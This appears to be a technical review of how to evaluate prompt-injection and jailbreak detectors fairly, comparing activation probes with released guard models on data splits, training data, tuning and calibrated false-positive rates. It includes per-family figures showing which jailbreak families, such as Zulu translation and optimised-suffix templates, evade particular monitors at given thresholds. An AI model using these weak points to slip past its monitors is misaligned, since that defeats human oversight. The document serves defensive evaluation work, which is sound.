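| Remedy | Change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the probe so that its features do not reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| Give large datasets less weight, but more gently | −0.5 |
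| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks against benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Switch off 22 features that depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

None of the remedies comes close to closing the gap. The second, removing the directions that identify the dataset, is the most informative because removing random directions instead changed almost nothing. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of tool-based attacks. The activations that identify the source seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so a tester can't simply remove the former. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, and a better version of one might do more.

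Changing the data may work better than changing the probe. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, study attacks on websites, where a public benchmark sends every attack in the same request format. A classifier given only the format separated attacks from ordinary traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. After they inserted the attacks into real browsing requests, its AUROC was 0.496.

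The equivalent for prompts is a clean twin, the same conversation without the attack. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the standard test and 0.87 when each attack was compared with its own twin. Training on matched benign examples raised the second figure to 0.98, but only in applications the probe had been trained on.

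### Holding out the benign prompts too

A tester who holds out attacks but draws all the benign prompts from one pool has made only half of the test strict. Fomin's probe classified 99.2% of the emails in one benign dataset correctly when other emails from it were in training, and 82.6% when none were. Since every email in that dataset is benign, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. (The two figures come from different samples of the emails.)

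Using the same source of benign prompts for training and testing can also inflate the detection rate. A detector that has learned to flag whatever looks unlike its benign training prompts will catch nearly any new attack family, along with many harmless prompts of a new kind. This could explain a result in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026). With each of four attack families held out in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average and raised no false alarms. The benign prompts for training, tuning and testing came from a single pool, so the test gives little idea of how the detector would treat other benign traffic.

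Leave-one-dataset-out holds out each attack dataset and each benign source separately, so a probe tested on unseen attacks has been trained on every benign source. A stricter version would hold out one attack dataset and one benign source together. This would take 30 training runs for the six all-attack and five all-benign datasets in Fomin's benchmark.

### Holding out a whole category

Leaving a dataset out of training achieves little if another dataset with much the same attacks stays in. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests a defence on 100 jailbreaks from a public collection of prompts found in the wild. The training set is a separate dataset, but its makers report that they took their jailbreaks from the same collection.

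The obvious response is to leave out every dataset of the same kind together. Fomin compared the two approaches using four broad categories, with these accuracies on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

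Overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8. The drop was by far the largest for plain harmful requests, a category made up of two datasets with very similar activations, AdvBench and HarmBench. When only one was left out, the training data still included similar examples from the other.

Accuracy on jailbreaks barely changed, perhaps because one of the two datasets in that category is mostly role-play and the other is multilingual, so each was already new to a probe trained on the other. A stricter split doesn't always lower accuracy. On one set of email attacks, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out.

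An average over a category can hide large differences between datasets. With one dataset held out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. When comparing the probe with a guard model, it makes sense to hold out datasets as a group if they share a method or source, and to report each dataset's result separately.

### Splitting by date

Splitting by date comes closest to what an operator faces, because the detector is trained on attacks known up to some day and tested on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. Its detector, a text classifier trained on the first month, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

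That rise probably understates how hard new attacks are to detect. Many of the jailbreaks come from a website where users voted on templates, and Piet and colleagues sampled each day's templates in proportion to the votes. A template popular in the first month can therefore reappear in the test period. Suppose 90% of the later jailbreaks used old templates, and the detector still missed only 0.2% of those. It would then have to miss about 53% of the rest to reach 5.5% overall. Real traffic also contains old attacks, so the 5.5% overall rate is the right one for predicting how many jailbreaks get through. To judge how a detector handles new attacks, the tester should score first-time templates separately.

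Attacks from different dates can also differ in other ways. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests defences for models that accept images, using seven attacks from the development period and four added over six weeks later. All four late attacks put the harmful content in an image, while five of the seven earlier ones used text. Comparing the late attacks with only the two earlier image attacks showed that the split was actually between images and text. Splitting jailbreaks by date has the same weakness if, for example, most of the later ones are in a new language.

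### Which detector a split favours

A random split helps any detector that the tester trains on the pool, usually the probe. The split doesn't change an off-the-shelf guard model's score on a given prompt. In Fomin's tests, the probe caught 99.5% of password-extraction attempts when it had trained on others from the same source, and 79.4% when it had not. PromptGuard 2, one such guard model, caught all of them, so its lead over the probe grew from 0.5 to 20.6 percentage points.

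For their benchmark, Zizzo and colleagues trained several text classifiers on 18 datasets, held out a fifth of the prompts for testing, and reserved nine other datasets as an out-of-distribution test. A fixed split like this, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also uses, needs only one training run. On the held-out prompts from the 18 datasets, their best classifier caught 96.3% of attacks and Granite Guardian, a ready-made guard model, caught 91.6%. On the nine reserved datasets, the classifier caught 91.0% and the guard model 94.4%. But the published figures imply that the guard model also raised more false alarms on those datasets, flagging about 5.2% of benign prompts, against 2.9% for the classifier.

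The two groups of datasets also differ in difficulty. Llama Guard 2 caught 73.3% of the attacks in the familiar datasets and 49.7% in the reserved ones, while ProtectAI's ready-made detector caught 21.7% and 55.1%. Zizzo and colleagues trained neither detector, so the split can't have caused either change. The drop in their own classifier's score therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar data and different prompts.

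Kisielewicz and colleagues avoid this by changing the training data and keeping the test attacks the same. They trained a text classifier ten times without any path traversal attacks, which try to reach private files on a web server. At a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign traffic, the classifier flagged 50% to 81% of these attacks, depending on the run. When its training data included other path traversal attacks, it flagged nearly all of the same requests. Two ready-made models, used without retraining, flagged at least 97.6% of every family in both cases.

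Such a result may overstate how well the ready-made models detect unfamiliar attacks. Their makers have not disclosed the training data, which may include these public attacks, so the family may have been new only to the classifier. A guard model may also have been trained on the held-out attacks. If so, a strict split removes them only from the probe's training data, and the guard keeps its advantage.

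A tester can measure how much the split affects the comparison by training the probe twice, once with other examples of the tested attack family and once without, and running both versions on the same test prompts. Suppose the probe catches 92% of the attacks when it has trained on their family and 65% when it has not, while the guard catches 80%. The probe is then the better choice against families the operator has already collected, but the guard is better against a new family until the operator has labeled some examples and retrained the probe.

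## Training both detectors on the same examples

A strict split leaves a released guard model's training data unchanged, so the guard and the probe still differ in training data as well as in input. Training data alone can determine which detector scores higher. Sadhu and colleagues fitted the same activation readout to 320 examples from each of seven safety datasets in turn, and tested each version on breaches of written regulations. The AUROC ranged from 0.560 to 0.875. Llama Guard 3, which was also trained on safety data, scored 0.749 on a slightly different selection of the same cases. The readout scored higher than this guard when fitted to four of the datasets and lower when fitted to the other three, although the method, the protected model and the number of examples stayed the same.

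### Filling in the missing combinations

A comparison between a probe trained on the benchmark's own pool of prompts and a guard model as released covers only two of the four combinations of detector type and training data. The other two are a text classifier fine-tuned on the pool and a probe trained on the guard's data. The detection rates below are invented, and all four detectors have the same false-positive rate.

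| What the detector reads | Trained on the pool | Trained on the guard's data |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 70% | 50% |
| Text | 75% | 60% (the released guard) |

With only the pool-trained probe and the released guard, the probe seems to win by 10 points. The fine-tuned text classifier splits that lead into two parts:

70 − 60 = (70 − 75) + (75 − 60) = −5 + 15

The −5 compares activations with text when both detectors learn from the pool, and text does better. The +15 compares the pool with the guard's data for a detector that reads text. The probe trained on the guard's data gives another way to split the lead:

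70 − 60 = (70 − 50) + (50 − 60) = 20 − 10

The text-based detector also does better when both detectors learn from the guard's data, by 10 points compared with 5 when both learn from the pool. So the probe's lead comes entirely from training on the pool, perhaps because the pool's prompts resemble the test prompts. A tester should report both margins because neither is the "true" one.

The text-only baseline can be a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. With that added, the useful differences are:

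| Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probe minus fine-tuned text classifier, both trained on the pool | Activations against text, given the pool |
| Probe trained on the guard's data minus released guard | Activations against text, given the guard's data |
| Fine-tuned text classifier minus released guard | The pool against the guard's data, for text |
| Probe trained on the pool minus probe trained on the guard's data | The pool against the guard's data, for activations |
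| Probe minus bag-of-words model, both trained on the pool | What the probe finds beyond vocabulary |

Each difference can also reflect other factors. Fine-tuning adjusts a whole network, for example, while a linear probe fits a few thousand weights, so the first row compares two amounts of training as well as two inputs. The base models can also differ in size. McKenzie and colleagues used the same synthetic prompts to train probes and to fine-tune language models, but their main probe read a model with 70 billion parameters, and the largest model they fine-tuned had 12 billion. A probe they trained on an 8-billion-parameter model had a mean AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.916 for the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model. An operator who already runs the large model gets that benefit without running another model, but the difference in model size confounds a test of activations against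 text.

A tester should fine-tune a text classifier from the protected model's weights to compare it with the probe, and from the guard's base model to compare it with the released guard. If these are different models, a complete comparison needs two fine-tuned classifiers.

A tester can train a probe on the guard's data only if the guard's makers have published it. Sadhu and colleagues could only roughly estimate how much data several guards were trained on: about 87,000 examples for WildGuard, between 10,000 and 100,000 for Llama Guard 3, and around a million for Qwen3Guard. Even an exact count wouldn't help, because the tester needs the prompts themselves. If the makers have published only part of the data, the tester can train both a probe and a new text classifier on that part. This still compares activations with text on the same data, but it can't explain the released guard's score.

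The published labels may also mark plain harmful requests as positives, whereas the pool's labels mark jailbreak attempts. If so, the tester has to relabel one of the two sets.

### Tuning on the test attacks

A tester who tries many versions of a probe and keeps the one that catches the most test attacks has in effect trained on those attacks, because the choice uses the test labels. The measured detection rate is then too high, whether the versions differ in layer, token position, pooling (how the probe combines several tokens) or random seed.

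Suppose a probe would catch 60% of an attack family at any of 32 layers, and the test contains 100 attacks from that family. The standard error of each layer's result is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points

The highest of 32 independent results is, on average, about 2.1 standard errors too high, so the chosen layer would seem to catch about 70% of the attacks. If the tester tries only four versions of an equally good guard, the best would seem to catch about 65%. Layers of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, but trying more versions of a detector still tends to inflate its result more.

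Probes on different layers can perform equally well on familiar data but differ on new attacks. In *False Sense of Security*, probes on the middle and last layers of Llama-3.1-8B had 99.6% and 99.5% accuracy on prompts from the datasets they had trained on. On AdvBench, which was new to both, their accuracy was 31.7% and 41.7%. Accuracy on the familiar prompts did not predict that 10-point difference. A tester who used AdvBench to choose between the layers could no longer use it to test the chosen probe on unseen data.

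Setting aside another attack family or dataset just for tuning avoids this problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does this with 450 prompts divided into eight groups, each of which is the test group once. To choose the layer, the procedure fits a simple direction on six of the other seven groups and scores it on the one left out, repeating this until each of the seven has been left out once. On Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on the test group.

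Sadhu and colleagues measured how much a search over layers can achieve without any other training. They drew 200 random directions in activation space, scored each text by how far its activations lay along a direction, and searched for the best layer as they had for their readout. A random direction is equally likely to point the right or wrong way, so its AUROC should average about 0.5. After the search, the average was 0.714 on their main task, even though they chose the layer on separate cases. Choosing a layer is a weak form of training, because it finds one where the random direction happens to separate the two classes correctly.

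The effect was smaller on two unrelated tasks, where random directions scored 0.50 to 0.65 with a search and 0.49 to 0.51 without one. More data didn't remove it, and on film reviews the average was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs of examples. Random directions are therefore a useful control for any probe chosen by searching over layers. The readout's in-domain AUROC of 0.952 is less impressive against a baseline of 0.714 than against 0.5.

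A guard model can perform poorly because its training settings were not tuned enough. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B twice, combining either 4 or 128 batches of examples before each weight update. On a set of tool-use conversations, the classifier's AUROC was about 0.9 with 4 batches and below 0.7 with 128. A tester who had tried only 128 could easily have concluded that activations are better than text for detection. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that limited tuning is also why this model did worse on unfamiliar data than the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

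Equal tuning means giving both detectors the same number of tries and using the same validation attacks to choose the best try for each. Every layer, pooling method, learning rate or prompt template tested counts as a try. Results across random seeds should be reported as an average and spread, because an operator can't know in advance which seed will do best on new attacks.

### How many examples each detector needs

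Even when both detectors train on the same data, which one does better can depend on the number of examples. A probe could beat a guard model when both train on 500 examples, for instance, but not when both train on 50,000. The probe may need few examples because it has few weights to fit and the activations it reads may already separate attacks from benign prompts. Fine-tuning can change the guard model's whole network, so the guard model may keep improving with more examples after the probe has stopped.

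*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) plots AUROC against the number of positive training examples. It uses activations from a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. It compares three kinds of probe with asking the model whether the label applies, which needs no training examples.

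The simplest probe read the activations at the last token of the passage. The prompted probe added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and read the activations at the end of the question. The third kind used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It took each feature's highest value in the passage and fitted a linear classifier to those values.

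With few examples, the prompted probe was usually the best of the three and had its largest lead over the plain probe. With more examples, the autoencoder probe roughly caught up with it, and any of the three could beat asking the model. On wrong answers, all the probes were much better than the model's own verdict. On film reviews, the autoencoder probe did worse than the others when examples were scarce, apparently because the last token already holds most of the information and the other tokens add noise.

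Even with "more examples", the moderation tasks had very few to train on. The sizes of the test sets imply that only about 600 harassing passages and 900 violent ones were available. The autoencoder was also trained on about 144 billion tokens of unlabelled text, so a count of labelled examples leaves out most of the data behind the probe that uses it. The prompted probe also needs more computation than the plain probe, because it has to process a question.

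These curves can't show whether a probe needs fewer examples than a text classifier, because Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune one. They mention that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks. They call this anecdotal, and the comparison is confounded because both the detector and the training data differ. They also tried putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt, but this didn't help and tended to make moderation worse. They compared several layers and other settings for their probes but describe only a training set and a test set, so the test passages may have influenced those choices and given the probes an advantage.

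McKenzie and colleagues trained both kinds of detector on growing samples of the same data, up to about 8,000 synthetic prompts. Their probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters and fewer than one with 8 billion. A probe that averages the activations did best with little data, but probes that learn which tokens to weight overtook it when given more examples. So a tester should choose the probe's design again at each training size.

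In the study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, which used far more training prompts, the full-size classifier beat the linear probes. This fits the idea that the two curves cross somewhere, but the tasks and models are different, so only a test on one task could confirm it.

A few examples from the place where a detector will run may improve it more than many from elsewhere. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes, and with more of these examples the probes outperformed the best prompted model. This shows that an operator can improve a probe with little labelled data. But McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, so a fine-tuned guard might have improved just as much.

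A tester with 10,000 labelled prompts could train both detectors on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of them, repeating the two smaller sizes with several random samples. An operator can then look up the result for the number of labelled prompts they expect to have.

### What word counts can match

Sadhu and colleagues built their readout by subtracting the average activations of violating examples from those of compliant ones, then scored new texts along the resulting direction. The word-based classifier used TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and it matched the readout's mean AUROC of 0.728 on held-out datasets. Random directions averaged only 0.557, so the readout clearly captured information that carries over to new datasets, though on average it was no more useful than the word-based classifier. The readout scored higher than that classifier on five datasets and lower on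 six. On the legal questions dataset, it scored 0.549, no better than random directions at 0.555.

Another of their controls uses activations but no examples of the task. They found the direction that separates positive from negative film reviews and used it, unchanged, to detect breaches of regulations. Its mean AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.952 for the readout and 0.896 for word counts. The direction presumably works simply because descriptions of violations sound more negative.

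This control changed the result of a test they had committed to in advance, which required the readout to beat the strongest simple baseline in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains. The readout did so in only 11 and failed. An earlier calculation had given 13, partly because a filter had accidentally dropped the film-review direction from the baselines.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found the clearer advantage for probes on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that share alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe but would be unsafe if it asked about a person. Each of the eight rounds tested the detectors on types of prompt absent from the training data, and all four probes beat the text classifier every time.

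The text classifier's AUROC of 0.728 came from counting sequences of three to five characters, the best of four versions tried. Counting single words gave 0.679, adding pairs of words gave 0.680, and prompt length alone gave 0.508. A tester who had stopped at single words would have overstated the probes' lead by about 0.05. Choosing the version with the best test score slightly favours the text classifier, which makes the probes' win more convincing.

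The probes' smaller lead on the second dataset, OR-Bench, may come from its safe prompts, many of which sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmful-sounding prompts, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to whether a prompt sounds harmful, as a word counter would.

In *False Sense of Security*, a classifier based on word counts came close to matching the probes. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the test and training prompts came from the same datasets. The classifier, Naive Bayes, adds up the evidence from individual words and short phrases, and was 84% to 100% accurate, usually above 95%. Probes on the model's first layer, where it has barely begun to process the text, were 94% to 98% accurate. Telling these harmful requests from everyday instructions evidently takes very little understanding. The paper doesn't report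 how accurate Naive Bayes was on unseen datasets, where the probes did badly.

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) addresses the same problem by removing the words that best predict the label. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper concludes that the probes depended on surface cues, and so large a fall does show that the words mattered a great deal. But a probe with no information left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that in more than nine in ten pairs, the probe ranked the harmless prompt as more likely to be malicious than the malicious one. The remaining text therefore still carried a strong signal, but the probe scored it in the wrong direction. Removing the words may itself have made the malicious prompts look unusually harmless.

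McKenzie and colleagues report the clearest advantage for a probe. They trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same synthetic prompts as the probe, after trying several versions of it, and the probe did far better on six datasets from other sources. But they had used a bag-of-words model to remove training prompts that relied too heavily on telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial". Both detectors trained on the filtered data, but the filter removed the kind of cue that a TF-IDF classifier relies on. Their task was also to detect high-stakes conversations, so the margin may be different for jailbreaks.

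### What a tie with word counts means

When a probe ties with a word counter, the test is often too easy to show whether the probe has learned anything better than word cues. If the word counter is right on 98 of 100 prompts, even a perfect detector could get only 2 more right. Sadhu and colleagues found this problem in several public benchmarks for regulatory compliance. On one of them, DynaBench, a bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 0.982 without access to the policy that the conversations were supposed to follow.

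That figure came from training and testing on different parts of the same test set. When Sadhu and colleagues trained the bag-of-words model on the benchmark's separate training set, it did little better than guessing. A text-only baseline therefore needs the same training and test prompts as the probe. Otherwise, a tie between them could result from how the data was split.

Two detectors can also tie while catching different attacks. If each catches 80 of 100 attacks and they have 64 in common, each catches 16 that the other misses. In that case, the probe can't be relying only on the words the baseline relies on. Listing the attacks that only one detector catches requires no extra experiments.

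Even a probe that does rely on words may be missing information that the activations contain. *False Sense of Security* asked three models directly whether prompts were harmful, and they were right on at least 99.2% of AdvBench. Probes that read the same three models, after training on other datasets, caught between 2% and 43% of it. The models could recognise these requests, but the probes had not learned to use that ability from their training examples. (Asking a question gives the model more to compute, so the answer may not have been present in the activations that the probes read.)

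A better test uses examples whose vocabulary doesn't predict the label. Sadhu and colleagues built one from 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios, in which each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so a word counter scores exactly 0.500. Probes trained on these cases stayed near chance on a model with 1 billion parameters but reached 0.616 and 0.670 on two models with 8 billion. Those scores are poor for a detector, but they are better evidence that the probes use something beyond word counts than a near-perfect score on an easy benchmark would be.

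Reordering the words can do the same for harmful requests. "Write a story about a burglar without instructions for picking a lock" contains the same words as "Write instructions for picking a lock without a story about a burglar". A bag-of-words model has to give both prompts the same score, so any detector that reliably ranks the request for instructions higher is using more than word counts.

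## Setting both detectors to the same false-positive rate

A detector gives each prompt a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Moving the threshold can change which detector looks better. In Fomin's comparison, the probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks at its default threshold of 0.5, while PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5%. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of benign prompts, compared with 0.4% for PromptGuard 2. When Fomin raised the probe's threshold until it flagged only 0.4% of benign prompts, the probe caught 20.4% of jailbreaks.

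The table shows what share of each kind of attack the detectors caught, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The last two columns show the probe at fixed thresholds of 0.9 and 0.5.

| Attack category | PromptGuard 2 (0.4%) | Probe (0.4%) | LlamaGuard (3.0%) | Probe (3.0%) | Probe at 0.9 (3.7%) | Probe at 0.5 (6.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 69.7% |
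| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% | 59.5% | 71.2% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% | 53.1% | 66.7% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% | 68.7% | 79.2% |
| Attacks through tools | – | 24.3% | – | 87.9% | 91.5% | 99.2% |

At LlamaGuard's false-positive rate, the probe does better than LlamaGuard in every category both could be run on except plain harmful requests, where LlamaGuard catches 97.4% and the probe 63.9%. At PromptGuard 2's rate, the probe does better only on plain harmful requests, and PromptGuard 2 does better in the other three categories. Fomin concludes that, at matched rates, the probe beats PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard and a prompted judge model on indirect injections. The figures support this for LlamaGuard and the judge, but not for PromptGuard 2.

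Fomin did not lower PromptGuard 2's threshold to compare it with the probe at a 3.0% false-positive rate. Lowering a threshold can only add detections, so at that rate PromptGuard 2 would still catch every password-extraction attempt and at least 48.5% of jailbreaks. It would therefore keep its lead on extraction. We can't tell from these figures whether it would also catch more jailbreaks than the probe, which caught 55.6%.

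By the same rule, some of the published figures are inconsistent. The probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections at a false-positive rate of 3.0% but only 53.1% at 3.7%, which can't happen if only the threshold changed. Fomin probably calculated the matched and fixed-threshold results in slightly different ways, so differences of a few percentage points between them mean little. Most of the gaps between the probe and PromptGuard 2 are much larger.

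### Choosing the threshold

A tester needs two sets of benign prompts that neither detector has trained on. One is the calibration set, C, and the other, B, is for checking the result. The tester first decides on a target false-positive rate, α, and scores every prompt in C with both detectors. Each detector then gets its own threshold, the (1 − α) quantile of its scores:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

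where s(x) is the detector's score for prompt x. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, τ is the 11th-highest score, so that ten prompts score above it. The tester then applies this threshold to B and calculates the realised false-positive rate:

realised rate = (number of prompts in B with s(x) > τ) / (number of prompts in B)

Only then should the tester run the attacks, without changing either threshold.

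This procedure works even if a score of 0.9 from a probe and 0.9 from a guard model correspond to very different chances that a prompt is an attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* cites evidence that neural networks are often overconfident, and that rescaling their scores can bring them closer to true probabilities. The usual rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so at a given false-positive rate a detector would flag the same prompts with or without it.

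The calibration set has to be large, because only its few highest scores determine the threshold. If a detector flags 2 of 200 benign prompts, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its true false-positive rate runs from 0.12% to 3.6%.

| Benign prompts | Flagged | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

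A small calibration set also makes the threshold slightly too low on average. If τ is the third-highest of 200 scores, the score of a new benign prompt from the same traffic is equally likely to fall into any of the 201 gaps below, between and above those scores. Three of the gaps are above τ, so the expected false-positive rate is 3/201, or about 1.5%. With 10,000 prompts, the same calculation gives 101/10,001, or almost exactly 1%.

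So two detectors with the same target false-positive rate can end up with quite different realised rates. If the probe's realised rate is 0.5% and the guard's is 2%, the guard raises four times as many false alarms and will probably catch more attacks for that reason alone. Testers should publish the realised rates next to the detection rates.

### What a 1% rate means in live traffic

Suppose 1 in 10,000 prompts is an attack, and a detector catches 70% of attacks and flags 1% of benign prompts. In a million prompts, it catches 70 of the 100 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign prompts. Only 70 of the 10,069 flagged prompts, or 0.7%, are attacks.

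In general, if π is the share of prompts that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are attacks = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In this example, catching every attack would raise the share of flagged prompts that are attacks only from 0.7% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 6.5%. For half of flagged prompts to be attacks, the detector could flag only about 7 in every 100,000 benign prompts. An operator whose detector has a 1% false-positive rate can hardly ban every user it flags, but could send flagged prompts for a second check.

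This problem is hard to see in a benchmark that contains many attacks. In Fomin's benchmark, 47% of prompts are malicious, and 98% of the same detector's flags would be correct. F1 has the same weakness, because it depends on the share of flags that are attacks. The threshold with the highest F1 on Fomin's pooled data was 0.01 (F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at 0.5). But the probe already flagged 6.8% of benign prompts at 0.5, and it must flag at least that many at 0.01, so an operator who copied that threshold from the benchmark would get many false alarms.

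### Thresholds that do not carry over

A threshold can also fail when the calibration prompts differ from those users send. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with four detectors that read a model's internals, on chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK, the detector they studied most closely, records how a prompt's activations across the model's layers rank against those of 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The others were a linear probe trained on the same 1,600 prompts, GradSafe, and HiddenDetect, which looks for signs of refusal in the activations.

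Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users, it rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the protected model.

With 200 calibration prompts, the false-positive rate is likely to differ somewhat from 5% by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could plausibly explain rates of up to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat led to fewer false positives than calibrating it on Dolly, so the high rates were mainly due to the kind of calibration prompt rather than the number.

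Part of the reason may be that Dolly also supplied some of the benign reference prompts for MTK and the linear probe. The calibration prompts were different, but they resembled the references and so scored low, which led to a low threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, because GradSafe doesn't use those references and its rate on ToxicChat still ranged from 7.8% to 30.4%.

This table gives false-positive rates on ToxicChat and detection rates averaged over the twelve attack families. The linear probe's results show how much a badly transferred threshold can inflate the detection rate.

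| Protected model | False positives, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | False positives, ToxicChat threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

If this probe were calibrated on Dolly, its reported detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate would be 20 to 36 percentage points too high. An equally good guard model calibrated on real traffic would then look much worse.

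In 19 of 20 cases, the Dolly thresholds also flagged more than 5% of prompts from WildChat, a second collection of real conversations. This count includes a text-based detector that measures how surprising a prompt's wording is. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though not perfectly. An operator without a log of its own traffic would therefore do better to calibrate on prompts from another chatbot's users than on curated instructions.

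Real traffic may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. These would tend to get high scores and push the threshold up, making the detector look worse at catching attacks than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues removed WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak and found little change, but subtler attacks could remain. A tester can check for them by reading the prompts that set the threshold. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a 1% target, there are only about ten per detector.

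Sadhu and colleagues, working on regulatory compliance, found that the direction their readout uses to score texts carried over to new domains much better than its threshold did. When they kept one threshold across domains, the false-positive rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%. The readout still ranked cases in a new domain fairly well, but it needed a new threshold there.

### What each family looks like at a low rate

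Recalibrating MTK on ToxicChat brought its false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. At these thresholds, it caught 55% to 74% of attacks on average, but results varied widely between families. The table includes only combinations of family and model on which MTK had an AUROC of at least 0.85.

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (a template with an optimised suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 2.6% |
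| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Mean of all twelve families | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

The first result in the table is especially sensitive to the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks when its realised false-positive rate was 5.4%, and all of them when the rate was 7.6%. Between those two settings, the number of false positives rose from 27 to 38 out of 500 benign prompts, and the number of attacks caught rose from 57 to 500.

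This can happen when the attacks in a family have nearly the same score. The released SAA prompts share a single request, which may be why their scores are so close together. Moving the threshold from just above that cluster to just below it raises detection from almost none of the attacks to all of them. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, MTK's AUROC of 0.942 on this family would mean a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same kind of comparison and found several families with far lower detection than expected from their AUROC.

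A benign test set of 500 prompts is too small to show reliably which side of such a cluster the threshold will be on in use. If 27 of 500 prompts are flagged, the true false-positive rate could be from about 3.6% to 7.8%. So neither 11.4% nor 100% is a good description of how well MTK detects this family on Llama-2. A tester who finds such a steep change should publish detection rates over a range of false-positive rates. On Llama-3, by contrast, MTK's failure to detect SAA didn't depend on a small change in the threshold.

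Such gaps were common. At the 5% target, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. Which families MTK catches also depends on its reference prompts. At a 1% target, the internal detectors' average detection rates ranged from 0.8% to 41.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against ranking the detectors by these results, because they had to adapt some detectors to models that the original developers had not used.

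### Guards that give only a label

A tester who can see the probabilities behind a guard model's written label can use them as a score and calibrate it like a probe's. In their study of reusing a model's internal representations, Cunningham and colleagues got such a score from the protected model itself. They added a question asking whether the conversation contained information on biological weapons, started the answer with "The dialog was", and measured the probability the model gave to the dialog being harmful.

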